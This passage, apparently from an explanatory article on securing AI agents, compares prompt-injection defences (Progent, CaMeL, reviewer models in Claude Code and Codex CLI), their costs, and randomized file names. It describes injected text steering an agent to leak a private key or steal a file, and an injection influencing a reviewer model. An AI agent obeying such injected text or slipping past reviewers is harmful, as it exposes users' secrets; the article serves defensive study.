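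The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same general approach. It offers some evidence that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than filters that look for malicious text, but it falls far short of showing that those rules withstand a determined attacker.

### What these designs cost

In that experiment, Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by two-fifths and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The completion rate for messaging tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, while banking tasks were unaffected. A more capable model might write better policies and lose fewer tasks.

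CaMeL has a smaller loss, of seven percentage points, but uses nearly three times as many tokens. Developers also have to rebuild their agent around CaMeL's interpreter, whereas they can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools.

Some products use a second model to review each action, which can also use many tokens. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's reviewer read between 30,000 and 180,000 tokens per action, and Codex CLI's about 6,000. When the reviewing model failed to give a usable answer, both products blocked the action, which is the safe choice, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Both reviewers also read text that the agent wrote, so an injection that controls the agent may be able to influence the reviewer too.

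Writing the rules may be the hardest part. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a case they observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public. Each step is reasonable alone, and a fixed rule could prevent the leak only by forbidding something broad, such as all network access. They expect users to switch off such a rule very quickly.

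They propose setting rules for each call instead, and analysing each tool's code to find out what it does. A tool described as writing a file might also send usage data to its developer, which a rule based on the tool's name would miss. Their approach requires tool developers to build small sandboxes into their code and assumes somebody has already written the right policy.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar when an email proposes one. A planning model that never reads the email can't decide whether to add the meeting. Such systems usually ask the user, who may approve the action without reading the request.

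### What random names still add

If the rules are correct and the agent cannot get around them, random names give the salary list no extra protection. They can help when a rule contains a mistake.

Suppose the rules block all but 2% of harmful calls, and the gaps affect both kinds of attack equally. With the invented rates used earlier, a passage containing the exact path succeeds 0.6% of the time under ordinary names, and one that describes the file succeeds 0.45% of the time. Random names would therefore prevent 15 thefts in 10,000 attempts by an adaptive attacker, compared with 750 if there were no rules, though the proportional reduction is the same.

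Random names would help more against an attacker who never rewrites the exploit, and against a program with a hard-coded path that the sandbox's rules fail to block. Expired aliases can also serve as decoys, because a call that uses one shows that names have leaked, which a blocked call alone would not show.

A harness that already gives each task a limited table of files needs fairly little extra engineering, because it only has to replace the ordinary names with random ones. However, the agent would still have to work with unfamiliar names.
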